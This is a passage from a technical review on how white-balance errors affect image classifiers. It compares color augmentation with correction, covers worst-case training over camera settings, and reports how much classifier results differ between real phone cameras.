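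Most of color matching's lead over jitter comes from one test, in which the network was trained on tissue slides with one stain and tested on slides with another. Color matching scored 0.87 on that test, jitter 0.71 and no augmentation 0.61. Without that test, the means for matching and jitter are about 0.53 and 0.52. On slides from a hospital absent from training, both methods raised balanced accuracy from 0.63 to more than 0.9. The test with photographs of the retina comes closest to a change of camera, and neither method helped there, with scores of 0.22 without augmentation, 0.19 with jitter and 0.21 with matching. Doerrich and colleagues attribute this to unequal class sizes rather than color, so the result is weak evidence about cameras.

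Converting training images to grayscale gave a mean of 0.45, the same as no augmentation. Training a medical classifier to ignore color can make it lose useful information. Watanabe and colleagues found a similar problem with a robot trained with random hue changes, which then often picked up the wrong ball.

### Correcting the picture instead

Correcting the image has one obvious advantage over retraining: it works with a network that nobody can retrain. In their raw-file test, Afifi and Brown ran every network on the pictures with varied white-balance settings, before and after correction.

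| Training pictures | SmallNet, uncorrected test pictures | SmallNet, corrected test pictures | AlexNet, uncorrected test pictures | AlexNet, corrected test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.404 | 0.461 | 0.734 | 0.772 |
| Corrected | 0.471 | 0.492 | 0.757 | 0.784 |
| Plus emulated casts | 0.496 | 0.484 | 0.788 | 0.787 |

Correcting only the test pictures recovered 3.8 of the 5.8 points AlexNet had lost and 5.7 of SmallNet's 6.3. Correcting the training pictures as well brought both networks to within 0.4 points of emulator training. That gap is about two photographs, too small to show which strategy is better. Adding correction to emulator training left AlexNet's score unchanged and made SmallNet's slightly worse.

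Training on corrected pictures also improved accuracy when the test pictures kept their color casts, by 2.3 points for AlexNet and 6.7 for SmallNet. This is surprising, because correction should make the training colors more uniform and leave the network less prepared for casts. Afifi and Brown do not explain the gain, but the correction may be inaccurate enough on tiny pictures to add some color variety.

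They also did not correct the well-balanced renderings, so it is unknown whether correction harms classification of good pictures. It might, because the correction can misjudge the light, just as auto white balance can. Augmentation avoids this risk and adds no work when the network is in use, whereas correction has to process every frame.

Color correction can remove information that a classifier needs. *Insect-Wing Structured Microfluidic System for Reservoir Computing* (2025) trained models to classify videos of fluid patterns in a small chip. Gray-world correction made the videos look better, but accuracy with it never exceeded 82%, compared with 87% without it. The correction would erase any difference between classes in the average color of a frame.

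A better correction method may avoid much of this damage. The clearest recent evidence comes from a different task, lighting estimation, in which a network uses one photograph of a room to predict the light from all directions. In *Improving the color accuracy of lighting estimation models*, Zhang, Lalonde and colleagues compared training on recolored pictures, adding a training penalty for wrong colors, and correcting images with the white-balance network from *Deep White-Balance Editing*. They used their own photographs of 78 indoor scenes at various white-balance settings.

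The recolored training pictures and the penalty both made the predicted colors less accurate than the unmodified network's. Correcting the image made them more accurate, and it worked best when the researchers applied it only at test time. The advantage grew as a picture's white balance moved further from the camera's auto setting. Correction also helped three other lighting networks without retraining, though it helped two of them less.

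These results do not carry over directly to classification. A lighting network has to report the color of the light, so the researchers corrected the picture, ran the network, and then put the removed color back into its prediction with a fitted 3×3 matrix. A classifier only has to name the object and can ignore the light's color, so augmentation could fail in lighting estimation and still help a classifier. The experiment shows that a correction network from 2020 can handle errors from a real camera's own settings, which Afifi and Brown did not test.

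Studies of skin lesions differ on whether to correct color. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* corrects every picture with the p = 6 version of the method that lies between gray-world and white-patch. It cites an older result in which this step raised sensitivity (the share of melanomas caught) from 71% to 79.7% and specificity (the share of harmless lesions recognized as harmless) from 55% to 76%. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* deliberately leaves color differences between devices in its pictures to make the network more robust, and adds small random changes of hue.

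Some reports of large gains from correction are weak evidence. *Optimisation of Image Data Preparation Using Hybrid White Balance Method* (Priyatna, Abdurahman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gain in sorting straw mushrooms by quality. Mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a detector finds objects without false alarms, rose from about 0.927 to about 0.994. But the set contained only 105 pictures, taken in a box with controlled lighting. The processing also brightened the pictures, filled in the background and sharpened edges, so the gain may have little to do with white balance.

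In *Automated Disentangling Analysis of Skin Colour for Lesion Images*, Yang, Rezk and colleagues (2026) make a rare direct comparison of augmentation and correction in one classifier. They trained a network to describe the overall skin color in a photograph with a few numbers, which reflect the combined effect of skin tone, lighting and the camera's white balance. Given different numbers, the network can redraw the picture in another color. For augmentation, they redrew the training pictures in colors taken from the test pictures, without using the test labels. For correction, they redrew all training and test pictures in one average color.

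They trained ResNet-50 ten times with each approach to tell malignant lesions from harmless ones. Average accuracy was 0.772 with augmentation and 0.764 with correction, with standard deviations between runs of 0.014 and 0.036. The difference is well within this spread, even though augmentation had the advantage of training on the test colors. Both approaches did better than ordinary training. However, the correction network tended to change the color of scars and ink marks along with the skin, and the classifier became significantly less accurate when the researchers left out the step that repairs this.

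## How is the most damaging white balance found and trained against?

The most damaging white balance for a picture is the allowed setting at which the network's loss is highest. If only the emulator's ten settings are allowed, a program can try them all. A continuous range of color temperatures calls for a grid, random draws or a gradient search. Researchers have run such searches on a simulated camera pipeline, and have trained networks against the worst changes of color and light in general. No published study seems to train a classifier against the worst white balance itself.

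### The training problem

Worst-case training is a min-max problem. The goal is to find the network weights θ that give the lowest average loss L when each training picture x appears under its most damaging setting t from the allowed set T. The program has to search for the worst settings again for every batch of pictures, because they change as the network learns. For example, once the network can classify a ship under a blue cast, an orange cast may become harder.

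In most adversarial training, T contains tiny changes to individual pixels instead of camera settings. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses a common limit for CIFAR-10, 8/255, which is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The invented bluish cast in the emulator example raised the blue value of a middle gray by 0.15, about five times that limit, so training within the limit never includes a cast that strong.

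Training on pixel noise can make a network more sensitive to color. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) tested such networks on pictures reduced to a single average color. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they did better than both ordinary networks and guessing, so they relied more on average color. On ImageNet, adding a colored border five pixels wide reduced their accuracy more than twice as much as that of ordinary networks, although the border covered less than 9% of the picture. The drop also varied more with the border's color. A white-balance error shifts the average color of the whole picture, so networks trained this way may handle it worse than ordinary ones.

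### Why average accuracy hides the worst case

Worst-of-ten accuracy is the share of pictures that a network labels correctly at all ten settings. If a network labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly at each setting, its average accuracy is 90%, but its worst-of-ten accuracy can be anything from 0% to 90%. It is 90% if the network fails on the same ten pictures every time, and 0% if it fails on a different ten at each setting, because the failures then cover all 100 pictures.

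A third score, between these two, is the accuracy on the whole collection at the single setting that makes that accuracy lowest. The table shows all three scores for four pictures and three settings.

| Picture | 2850 K | 5500 K | 7500 K | Right at every setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | right | right | right | yes |
| Frog | wrong | right | right | no |
| Cat | right | right | wrong | no |
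| Truck | wrong | right | right | no |
| Accuracy | 50% | 100% | 75% | 25% |

Average accuracy is 75%, the worst shared setting gives 50%, and choosing the worst setting separately for each picture gives 25%. Worst-case training chooses separately for each picture, which is always at least as harsh as using one shared setting. A shared setting describes a camera stuck on the wrong white balance, whereas auto white balance can fail differently on every picture.

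Afifi and Brown report only averages over the ten settings. After emulator training, AlexNet averaged 88.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures with emulated casts. Its error rates at the ten settings therefore add up to 111%, which is enough for every picture to be misclassified at least once. This means its worst-of-ten accuracy, the share of pictures it classifies correctly at all ten settings, could be anywhere from 0% to 88.9%. The true value is probably much closer to 88.9%, because a picture that is hard at one setting tends to be hard at the others. It could be calculated from the same pictures with a record of which of the ten versions of each one the network got wrong.

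### Trying all ten settings

The program searches the emulator's settings by making all ten versions of a training picture, running the network on each and keeping the one with the highest loss. This finds the exact worst case among those ten settings. It makes sense to add the original picture as an eleventh candidate, or to train on it in every round, so that the network stays accurate on pictures with good white balance.

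The ten color matrices for a picture depend on its colors and not on the network, so a developer can calculate them once before training. Each matrix has 27 numbers, which makes 270 per picture. At four bytes a number, the matrices for a million pictures take up about one gigabyte. The program can then recolor pictures as needed, without storing ten altered copies of each.

Finding the worst version and training only on that one also takes less computation than training on every version. Training on a picture typically takes about three times as much computation as classifying it, because the program then has to work out how to change the weights. If classifying a picture takes 1 unit, classifying ten versions and training on the worst takes about 13 units, compared with 3 for ordinary training and 30 for training on all ten.

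### Searching a range of color temperatures

The emulator omits many settings between 2850 and 7500 K. The mixing formula from the emulator section fills them in by blending a 2850 K version of the image with a 7500 K version, so the search only has to choose b, the share of the 2850 K version. Equal steps in b are equal steps in reciprocal temperature. The range covers about 218 reciprocal units, so a grid of 11 values has a spacing of about 22, and no temperature in the range is more than 11 units from a grid point.

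A grid becomes expensive when there are more numbers to choose. Adding tint with 11 values gives 121 combinations per picture. Random draws avoid this growth. If the most damaging settings make up a fraction p of all allowed settings, the chance that at least one of k draws lands among them is

1 − (1 − p)^k,

however many numbers describe a setting. Ten draws have a 65% chance of hitting the worst tenth of the settings and an 89% chance of hitting the worst fifth. But if only one setting in a thousand is really harmful, ten draws will almost always miss it.

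*Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (Volpi and Murino, 2019) shows how much a better search can matter. Volpi and Murino searched for combinations of ordinary photo edits that make a network fail. The 211 available edits included changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and sharpness, as well as separate strength controls for the red, green and blue channels, with 30 levels each. There are about nine million possible sequences of three edits and about 400 billion of five.

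One study compared random draws with an evolutionary search, which starts from ten random sequences of edits, recombines the most damaging ones, changes a few edits at random, and repeats. One of the targets, a widely used face detector, found the face in 87.8% of unaltered pictures. With five edits, 15,000 random draws lowered this to 51.6%, while the evolutionary search lowered it to 17.4% in about 6,000 tries. Testing with random draws alone would have made the detector seem far more robust than it was.

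Both methods need only the network's outputs. Each searches for the one sequence of edits that does the most harm across a whole set of pictures. The channel controls work like diagonal gains on the finished picture, but Volpi and Murino do not report how much of the damage came from them and how much from the other edits, so their results reveal little about the effect of white balance alone. White balance has only one or two parameters, so there are far fewer settings to search, and a fairly fine grid should be enough to find the most harmful one.

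### Following the gradient

A gradient search uses the network's own calculations to decide how to change the setting. It needs a setting that can vary smoothly, and the emulator offers ten separate ones. Mixing its ten matrices solves this problem. Take weights w₁ to w₁₀ that are zero or more and add up to one, and let

M_w = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + w₁₀M₁₀.

The emulator recolors a picture I by multiplying a matrix by the nine terms φ(I) of each pixel. Those terms are the same for all ten settings, so

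M_w φ(I) = Σ_i w_i M_i φ(I) = Σ_i w_i Î_i,

where Î_i is the picture rendered at setting i. Mixing the matrices therefore gives exactly the same result as rendering the ten pictures and averaging them pixel by pixel with the same weights. Because the weights add up to one, every pixel stays between its smallest and largest values in the ten pictures. The equality holds before the program clips values below 0 or above 1. If it clips the ten pictures first and then averages them, the clipped pixels come out differently.

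The loss now depends smoothly on the ten weights. Ordinary training software can calculate G, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each pixel value of the mixed picture. The effect of raising weight i is then

g_i = sum over all pixels and channels of G · Î_i.

One standard way to raise the loss while keeping the weights positive and their sum at one is to replace each weight with

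w_i e^(ηg_i) / Σ_k w_k e^(ηg_k),

where η sets the size of the step. Take only three settings with equal weights, effects of 0.6, 0 and −0.3, and η = 1. The new weights are 0.51, 0.28 and 0.21, so the mixture moves towards the first setting. The program repeats this for a few steps and trains on the final mixture.

The mixture may not match any real camera setting, because a camera applies its gains before the tone curve, and averaging two pictures after the curve does not give the same result as an intermediate gain. The table shows this for the curve f(x) = 3x² − 2x³ from the first section and an equal mix of two renderings, one with blue multiplied by 0.6 and the other by 1.4. It gives the single gain that would produce the mixed value at each of three brightness levels.

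| Correct blue value before the curve | Gain 0.6, after the curve | Gain 1.4, after the curve | Average of the two | Single gain with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.061 | 0.282 | 0.171 | 1.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.216 | 0.784 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.381 | 0.999 | 0.690 | 0.90 |

In the mixture, blue is slightly too strong in dark areas and too weak in bright ones, which no single gain can produce. The ten emulator matrices also come from two photo-finishing styles, so a mixture can combine styles that no camera combines. These differences from real camera output may be small compared with the emulator's own errors, but nobody appears to have measured them.

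It is also unclear whether a mixture can ever harm a network more than the most damaging of the ten original settings. It cannot if the classifier only takes weighted sums of pixel values and uses the usual cross-entropy loss, because that loss is a convex function of the picture and so, among all mixtures, is highest at one of the unmixed pictures. Trying all ten settings would then find the worst case exactly. The loss of a deep network is generally not convex, so a mixture could do more damage, but this would have to be tested by experiment.

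A gradient search can also miss the most damaging setting. Suppose the loss is 0.2 near the correct setting, 1.2 at the orange end of the range and 2.0 at the blue end. A search that starts slightly towards orange climbs to 1.2 and stops there. Starting from both ends, or trying a coarse grid first, avoids this. For color temperature alone, a grid is simpler and safer. Gradients become more useful as the number of settings grows, as in a search over a whole camera pipeline.

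### Searching a whole camera pipeline

Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022), in *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, searched the settings of a simulated ISP for values that make a classifier fail. They collected 940 raw microscope images of blood smears, which a ResNet-18 had to sort into nine classes, most of them types of white blood cell. They also collected 548 raw image tiles from a drone, in which a second network had to mark the cars.

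Their simulated pipeline has seven steps: black-level correction (subtracting the sensor's dark reading), demosaicing, white balance, color correction, sharpening, denoising and a power-law brightness curve. White balance is three free gains, one per channel, with no link to color temperature. The researchers wrote every step so that gradients pass through it, from the classifier's loss back to the settings. (They also compared twelve fixed versions of the pipeline.)

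Let p stand for all the pipeline settings, V for the pictures under the original settings, V_p for the same pictures under the settings p, and Y for the labels. The search looks for the p that minimizes

λ‖V − V_p‖² − L(V_p, Y).

The first term is a penalty that grows with the change in the pictures, and λ sets its strength. The search stays close to the original settings when λ is large and can alter the pictures a good deal when it is small. The second term has a minus sign, so the expression falls as the classifier's loss rises. All pictures share one p, so this too is a search for the worst shared setting.

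The researchers ran the search for 20 passes through the data at each of several penalty strengths, once changing all the settings together and once for each step alone. Accuracy on blood cells fell most when all the settings could change. Among single steps, black level and denoising did the most harm when the penalty was weak. White balance was not among the riskiest steps, and the paper shows its effect only as a plotted curve. Performance fell less for the network that marked cars than for the blood-cell classifier.

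The size of the change in a picture was a poor predictor of the drop in accuracy. At one penalty strength, changing the denoising filter altered the pictures almost twice as much as changing the black level, but lowered accuracy by about a third less. Changing the sharpening filter altered the pictures without lowering accuracy.

Three features of the experiment limit what it shows about white balance. The first is the penalty, which sums squared changes over all pixels and so is large for a cast that covers the whole picture. The invented cast that turns middle gray into (0.39, 0.50, 0.65) adds 0.035 per gray pixel, while an offset of 0.03 in one channel adds 0.0009, almost 40 times less. The ranking comes from the weak end of the penalty range, which reduces the disadvantage for large casts, but the comparison between steps still depends on how heavily the penalty weighs each kind of change.

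A wrong black level can also shift colors, as a wrong white balance does. The pipeline subtracts four separate numbers, one for each position in the sensor's two-by-two pattern of color filters. If the number for blue is 0.02 too low, a dark gray that should be 0.05 gets a blue value of 0.07, which is 40% too high, while a bright gray that should be 0.50 gets 0.52, which is 4% too high. This gives the shadows a color cast. Some of the harm from a wrong black level may therefore come from the color cast, although the paper does not separate this from the other effects.

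The finding that black level and denoising matter more than white balance comes from 940 microscope pictures of cells under a single lamp. That is a small set, and the pictures differ a great deal from everyday photographs, so the finding may not hold for a classifier that recognizes birds or fruit.

Oala and colleagues suggest that a developer could use the results to give a customer a list of which camera settings are safe to change and which to leave alone. They did not train a classifier against the harmful settings they found, but they did run the opposite search, adjusting the pipeline and the classifier together to lower the loss. Averaged over training, accuracy on very dark blood-cell pictures was 0.75 with the adjustable pipeline and 0.54 with a fixed one.

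Other researchers have attacked cameras by changing each picture separately. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes patterns that make a classifier fail after one camera's ISP or lens has processed them, but not after another's. The patterns produced a chosen wrong label more than 90% of the time. Other attacks search for a color change to the whole picture, using adversarial color filters or colored film placed in front of the lens. These attacks show that someone can alter pictures to fool a network, whereas a search over camera settings finds mistakes that a camera could make by itself.

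### Training against the worst changes of color and light

Volpi and Murino also used their searches to train networks. Training begins with unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. After every five passes through the data, the program searches for the sequence of five edits that most lowers the current network's accuracy on 2,000 training pictures and adds it to a list, which grows to 100 sequences. From then on, it applies a random sequence from the list to each training picture. Old sequences stay on the list, so the network keeps training on edits that were once the most damaging, which the min-max problem does not require.

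They compared this with ordinary training and with random augmentation using the same edits. The next table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs. For the two middle rows, they searched again for the worst edits for each trained network. STL is another photograph dataset with nearly the same classes.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Random edits | Edits found by random search | Edits found by evolutionary search |
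|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered CIFAR-10 | 94.6 | 94.4 | 95.0 | 94.6 |
| Worst edits, random search | 72.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Worst edits, evolutionary search | 56.5 | 86.2 | 86.7 | 91.3 |
| STL | 46.6 | 50.3 | 52.6 | 53.4 |

Random augmentation brought most of the gain, almost 30 points under the strongest search, and training on searched edits added at most another 5. None of the methods lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by more than a fraction of a point. The gain on STL is notable because no search produced those pictures. In a test on street scenes, where a network labels every pixel, training on searched edits beat random augmentation by only about one point.

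*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), which Robey's thesis includes as a chapter, offers a more general template. It replaces the camera setting t with a list of numbers δ that controls some natural change, such as the amount of snow in a scene, and it replaces the altered picture with G(x, δ), the output of a program or network that applies the change. Training then minimizes the average of

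max over δ in Δ of L(θ; G(x, δ), y),

where Δ is the allowed range. If a formula for the change is known, as it is for a rotated picture or a new background color, G can be that formula. Otherwise the researchers train a network to turn pictures of one kind into another, such as clear traffic signs into snowy ones. It learns from two separate collections and needs no matched pairs or labels. In their experiments, δ had eight numbers.

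The experiments used three ways of choosing δ during training. The first makes k random draws and keeps the one with the highest loss, the second follows the gradient for k steps, and the third makes k random draws and trains on all of them. All three also train on the original picture.

The paper compares the gradient search, picking the worst of k draws and training on all draws in nine tests, in which G came from one collection and the classifier worked on another. In five, the background of handwritten characters or small pictures of clothing changed from blue to red. The other four involved snow, brightness or loss of color. Picking the worst of k draws raised accuracy by 1 to 41 points over ordinary training. The gradient search was best in two tests, tied for best in one and trailed in six, by up to 5.3 points. Training on all draws came within 1.3 points of picking the worst draw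 in eight tests and beat it by 2.8 points in the ninth, on snow.

The results therefore strongly support training on a realistic model of the change, but they give almost no support to searching for its worst value. The tests put the search at a disadvantage, though, because the test pictures show the changed condition as it occurs in the collection, not at its most damaging. The scores are averages, so worst-case training could raise the lowest scores without changing the average.

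The version that picks the worst draw also searches less hard than its name suggests. According to the published steps, the program adds up the loss over the whole batch for each round of random draws and keeps the round with the highest total, rather than the worst draw for each picture. If a picture's loss varies from draw to draw like a normal distribution, the worst of ten draws for one picture is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Over a batch of 64 pictures, the high and low losses mostly cancel, so the chosen draws average only about 0.19 standard deviations above the mean. Training on draws barely harder than average would give nearly the same result as random augmentation, which may explain why the two did equally well.

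The same paper adds to the evidence that pixel noise is the wrong thing to train on. On traffic signs at the highest level of color loss, where most of the color was gone, a network trained on noise was right 64.9% of the time, compared with 78.8% for ordinary training and 89.4% for training on the most damaging samples from a model of color loss. The third network did best even though, unlike the other two, it had not been trained on labeled examples of mild color loss.

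In a test that did measure the worst case, training with the search worked better. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning (2020)* used photographs of about a thousand real scenes, each under 25 different lights, to train a network that relights a picture according to a short code. The researchers then trained a second network to label the material at each pixel, such as wood or metal, against the worst code within a set distance. Under the worst lighting at the largest distance, this network's accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 27.1% for one trained directly on the differently lit pictures. The same relighting network produced the training and test cases, as in Afifi and Brown's tests with the emulator.

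Few researchers have tested worst-case lighting with a real camera. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls (2018)* trained a network on CIFAR-100 plus images with harmful lighting, found by gradient search in a graphics program, and tested it on 500 real photographs. The paper describes the experiments as preliminary.

### What is missing for white balance

All the parts of worst-case white-balance training exist, but nobody seems to have combined them and reported the result. Afifi and Brown compare a wrong white balance to an adversarial attack, because it can make a network give any of many wrong answers, but they render a fixed set of ten settings and do not search for the most damaging one. *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* (2025) lists their paper among methods of attack, but it studies networks that estimate the color of the light, not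 networks that recognize objects. Newer work on lighting also uses varied conditions rather than a search. For *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (2026), researchers rendered each of 102,197 viewpoints in a virtual house under ordinary light and nine other lights, and imitated lighting changes in ImageNet pictures by randomly changing brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.

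The effect of adding worst-case training to the emulator therefore has to be inferred. Afifi and Brown's augmented networks already train on all ten versions of each picture, including the worst one. Searching for the worst version would only change how much each version counts, and the usual loss already gives hard examples more weight. Suppose nine versions of a picture have a cross-entropy loss of 0.1 and the tenth has a loss of 3.0. The network then gives the right label a probability of about 90% in each easy version and 5% in the hard one. The size of the gradient on the right label's score is one minus that probability, or about 0.095 for each easy version and 0.95 for the hard one. The hard version therefore supplies 53% of the total gradient in ordinary augmentation and 100% in worst-case training. The difference is real but not large, which is consistent with the modest gains that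 Volpi and Murino measured over random edits.

Worst-case training should help most if harmful settings are rare within the allowed range, so that random sampling seldom picks them. They seem unlikely to be rare when only color temperature varies, because much of its range produces a strong color cast. They are more likely to be rare when tint, temperature and photo-finishing vary together.

The search can also select color casts that remove the information the label depends on, a problem that random augmentation mostly avoids. Under a strong orange light, an unripe tomato can look ripe, and no network can tell the two apart from color alone. The loss is high at exactly that setting, so the search picks it every time, and training pushes the network to guess. Volpi and Murino contained this problem only by choosing mild edits, and they leave setting a proper limit to future work.

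The emulator also makes some pictures much less realistic than others. If strange colors confuse the network, choosing the version with the highest loss will favor the emulator's worst mistakes over errors a real camera would make. Random augmentation includes such pictures only as often as the emulator produces them. A developer with raw files could avoid this problem by searching over the real gains and rendering each candidate again, but this would take much more computation per picture.

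## How much do real cameras differ, and how much of the difference is white balance?

A classifier can label the same object differently depending on which phone took the picture. In one laboratory test this happened with about one picture in seven. In another, models trained on one phone's pictures lost about a fifth of their accuracy on another phone's. White balance contributes to these differences, but its share is uncertain because no published study seems to have swapped one real camera's white balance for another's while keeping everything else the same. Measurements of auto white-balance errors and tests of the other processing steps give a rough idea of it.

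### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

For *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a room with light-blocking curtains. The phones were a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR and cheaper models from LG, HTC and Motorola. The screen showed 1,537 pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, which the phones photographed from five angles. MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones and trained on ImageNet, then labeled the photographs.

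The classifier's accuracy was between 59% and 64% on every phone, but it labeled 14 to 17% of the pictures correctly on at least one phone and incorrectly on at least one other. Two phones can have the same accuracy and still differ in this way. For example, suppose the classifier labels 60 of 100 pictures correctly on each phone. If 8 pictures are right only on phone A and 8 others only on phone B, the results differ on 16 pictures.

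The network's label can change even between photographs from the same phone. The Galaxy S10 photographed a water bottle twice, about a second apart, without being touched in between, and the network labeled one photograph "water bottle" and the other "bubble". Labels still differed much less often between repeated shots from one phone than between shots from different phones. For most of the pictures whose labels differed between phones, the network had little confidence in either label, so a small change was enough to switch it.

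To look for causes, Cidon and colleagues varied one part of the process at a time.

| What varied | Accuracy | Pictures with both right and wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Five phones | 59% to 64% | 14% to 17% |
| Two programs converting the same raw files | 50.0% and 54.8% | 14.1% |
| Four file formats | 53.9% to 55.2% | 9.7% |
| Three levels of JPEG compression | 54.0% to 54.5% | 7.6% |
| Processor and operating system, same picture files | not given | 0.6% |

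These shares can't be added together, because the label of a picture that the network classifies with low confidence can flip for any of these reasons. Adobe Photoshop and ImageMagick stood in for two ISPs. The network's answers differed between the two programs about as often as they did among the five phones, although five phones give more chances for a difference. The 14.1% covers every difference between the programs, including tone and color conversion as well as white balance. File formats and compression hardly change a picture's overall color, yet they caused more than half as much disagreement as the programs did.

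When the researchers converted raw files from the Galaxy and the iPhone with the same program, the disagreement between the two phones fell by only about 11.5%. The remaining disagreement may come from the sensors and lenses, or from processing that a phone applies before it saves a "raw" file.

### Training on one phone and testing on another

In a harsher test, Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues (*HeteroSwitch*, 2024) used three phones each from Samsung, LG and Google (one high-end, one mid-range and one low-end, released at least two years apart). Each phone photographed ImageNet pictures from 12 classes on a monitor in a dark room. They trained a model on each phone's pictures and tested it on those from each of the other eight phones, which gives 72 combinations.

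Accuracy dropped in every combination, by 1.0% to 50.7%, with an average of 19.4%. These losses are probably relative to the accuracy on the training phone, because the paper calculates its other changes that way. A loss of 19.4% would then reduce an accuracy of 70% to about 56%. The next table groups the combinations by manufacturer.

| Training phone and test phone | Smallest loss | Average loss | Largest loss |
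|---|---|---|---|
| Both Google | 1.0% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Both LG | 11.0% | 14.8% | 19.1% |
| Both Samsung | 16.4% | 31.0% | 50.7% |
| Different manufacturers | 4.3% | 19.2% | 43.0% |

Across all three brands, the average loss was 20.1% between phones of the same brand and 19.2% between phones of different brands, which suggests that a manufacturer's house style is not the main difference between cameras. The largest loss occurred when a model trained on pictures from a Galaxy S9 was tested on pictures from a Galaxy S22, released four years later. The smallest was between the Pixel 2 and the Pixel 5, which the researchers describe as the two phones with the most similar hardware and software.

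The average of 19.4% does not apply to ordinary classifiers, because each of these models was trained on pictures from only one kind of phone, while a network trained on web photographs has pictures from many cameras in its training data. MobileNetV2 was trained on web photographs, and in the test by Cidon and colleagues its scores on its best and worst phones differed by only five points.

Both experiments also used a screen as the only light source. A monitor's white stays the same color during a test, so the phones were not exposed to most of the lighting changes that cause large white-balance errors in daily use, such as going from a household bulb to an overcast sky. Auto white balance could still go wrong when a displayed picture was mostly one color, but the results may understate how much white balance contributes to the differences between cameras.

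### Leaving out one processing stage at a time

When Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with the phones' raw files, the losses were larger, averaging between 31.7% and 56.4% depending on which phone supplied the test pictures. An ISP therefore removes more of the difference between phones than it adds, at least for phones whose sensors differ as much as these. White balance and the color matrix probably account for much of this reduction.

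They then built a software ISP with six stages: denoising, demosaicing, white balance, conversion to sRGB, tone and compression. They trained a model on pictures from the complete pipeline and tested it on pictures made with one stage left out or done by a different method. Demosaicing has to happen in some form, so they only changed its method. Leaving out white balance lowered accuracy the most, by 56.0%, followed by leaving out the tone stage, which lowered it by 49.2%.

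The test measures how much a network depends on a stage, not how much cameras differ in it. A sensor usually records green much more strongly than red or blue. Without the example gains of 2.0, 1 and 1.6 from the first section, a gray that should be (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) stays at (0.25, 0.50, 0.31), and the whole picture looks green. Without the tone stage, a surface that reflects 18% of the light has the value 0.18 instead of about 0.46, and the picture looks very dark. Phones do not normally produce finished pictures like these.

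Swapping one white-balance method for another comes closer to a real difference between phones. Kim and colleagues replaced the gray-world method with white-patch. They report a significant loss for this kind of change too, but show its size only in a chart. Even this swap may exaggerate the difference between phones, because current phones use better methods than either.

### How large real white-balance errors are

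Researchers measure a white-balance error as the angle between two colors, as in the cast-removal test of the first section. Here the two colors are the true color of the light, e, and the estimate, ê, each written as the readings a white surface would give in the raw image. The recovery angular error is

arccos( (e · ê) / (|e| |ê|) ).

*RL-AWB* (2026), a paper on white balance at night, also gives the reproduction angular error, which measures how far from white a white surface is after correction. This error is the angle between (1, 1, 1) and the channel-by-channel quotient e/ê.

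For example, suppose the true light is daylight, with a value of (0.50, 1, 0.625), and the camera estimates (0.55, 1, 0.575). The recovery error is 3.2°. Dividing the true values by the estimates gives (0.91, 1, 1.09), so white and gray objects come out slightly blue, and the reproduction error is 4.2°. If the same camera recorded white under a household bulb as (0.75, 1, 0.40), mistaking daylight for the bulb would give a recovery error of about 15°.

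The most useful current figures come from *Time-Aware Auto White Balance in Mobile Photography*, for which Samsung researchers took 3,224 raw photographs with the main camera of a Galaxy S24 Ultra. The scenes include sunsets, night scenes and colored LED lights, and the researchers used a color chart to measure the true color of the light in each. The table shows recovery errors in degrees on the 400 test photographs. C5 is a learned method designed to work across cameras, and the method in the last row also uses the time, the place and the camera's exposure settings.

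| Method | Average | Median | Average of worst quarter | Average of worst twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray-world | 6.23 | 6.01 | 12.43 | 18.05 |
| Largest value in each channel | 4.01 | 2.92 | 8.57 | 14.01 |
| C5, trained on other cameras | 3.22 | 2.51 | 6.97 | 10.54 |
| C5, with this phone's photographs added to its training | 1.91 | 1.24 | 4.57 | 8.43 |
| With time, place and exposure settings | 1.84 | 1.24 | 4.41 | 9.17 |

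With the best methods, half of the photographs in the collection have an error of about 1.2° or less, which is a faint cast. The worst twentieth have an average error of about 9°, more than half the gap between daylight and bulb in the example above, and the largest single error was 35°. Because a few errors are so large, the average error is a poor guide to how often a classifier would be given a photograph with a strong cast. The collection includes many unusual lights, so everyday photographs may have fewer large errors. On a set of pictures from conventional cameras, the same approach had an average error of 1.01° overall and 5.71° for the worst twentieth.

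Leaving out white balance, as the omission test does, amounts to assuming that the light is (1, 1, 1). For a camera that records white as (0.50, 1, 0.625), that assumption gives an error of 17°, about nine times the average error of the best method.

Brightness can add to the difference between cameras. *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* reports that several learned methods gave inconsistent estimates of a light's color in renderings of identical scenes with lights of the same color in different positions, which changed the brightness. Two phones that expose a scene differently could therefore choose different white balance even with the same method. Training on brightness changes that harm the estimates reduced the average error of six such methods by about 5%.

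### House styles and tints

In all of these figures, a manufacturer's deliberate departures from neutral count as errors. In the same Samsung study, an expert photographer chose the white balance that looked most natural for each scene. Twenty volunteers compared the photographer's version with the neutral one and preferred the photographer's in 72% of trials.

Zhao and colleagues photographed 257 scenes with each of three cameras on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra and measured how far each camera's white-balance setting was from C5's neutral estimate. They also photographed a color chart under 12 lights from 2000 to 7500 K and compared the cameras' settings with those of a Galaxy S24 Ultra. All values in the table are average angles in degrees.

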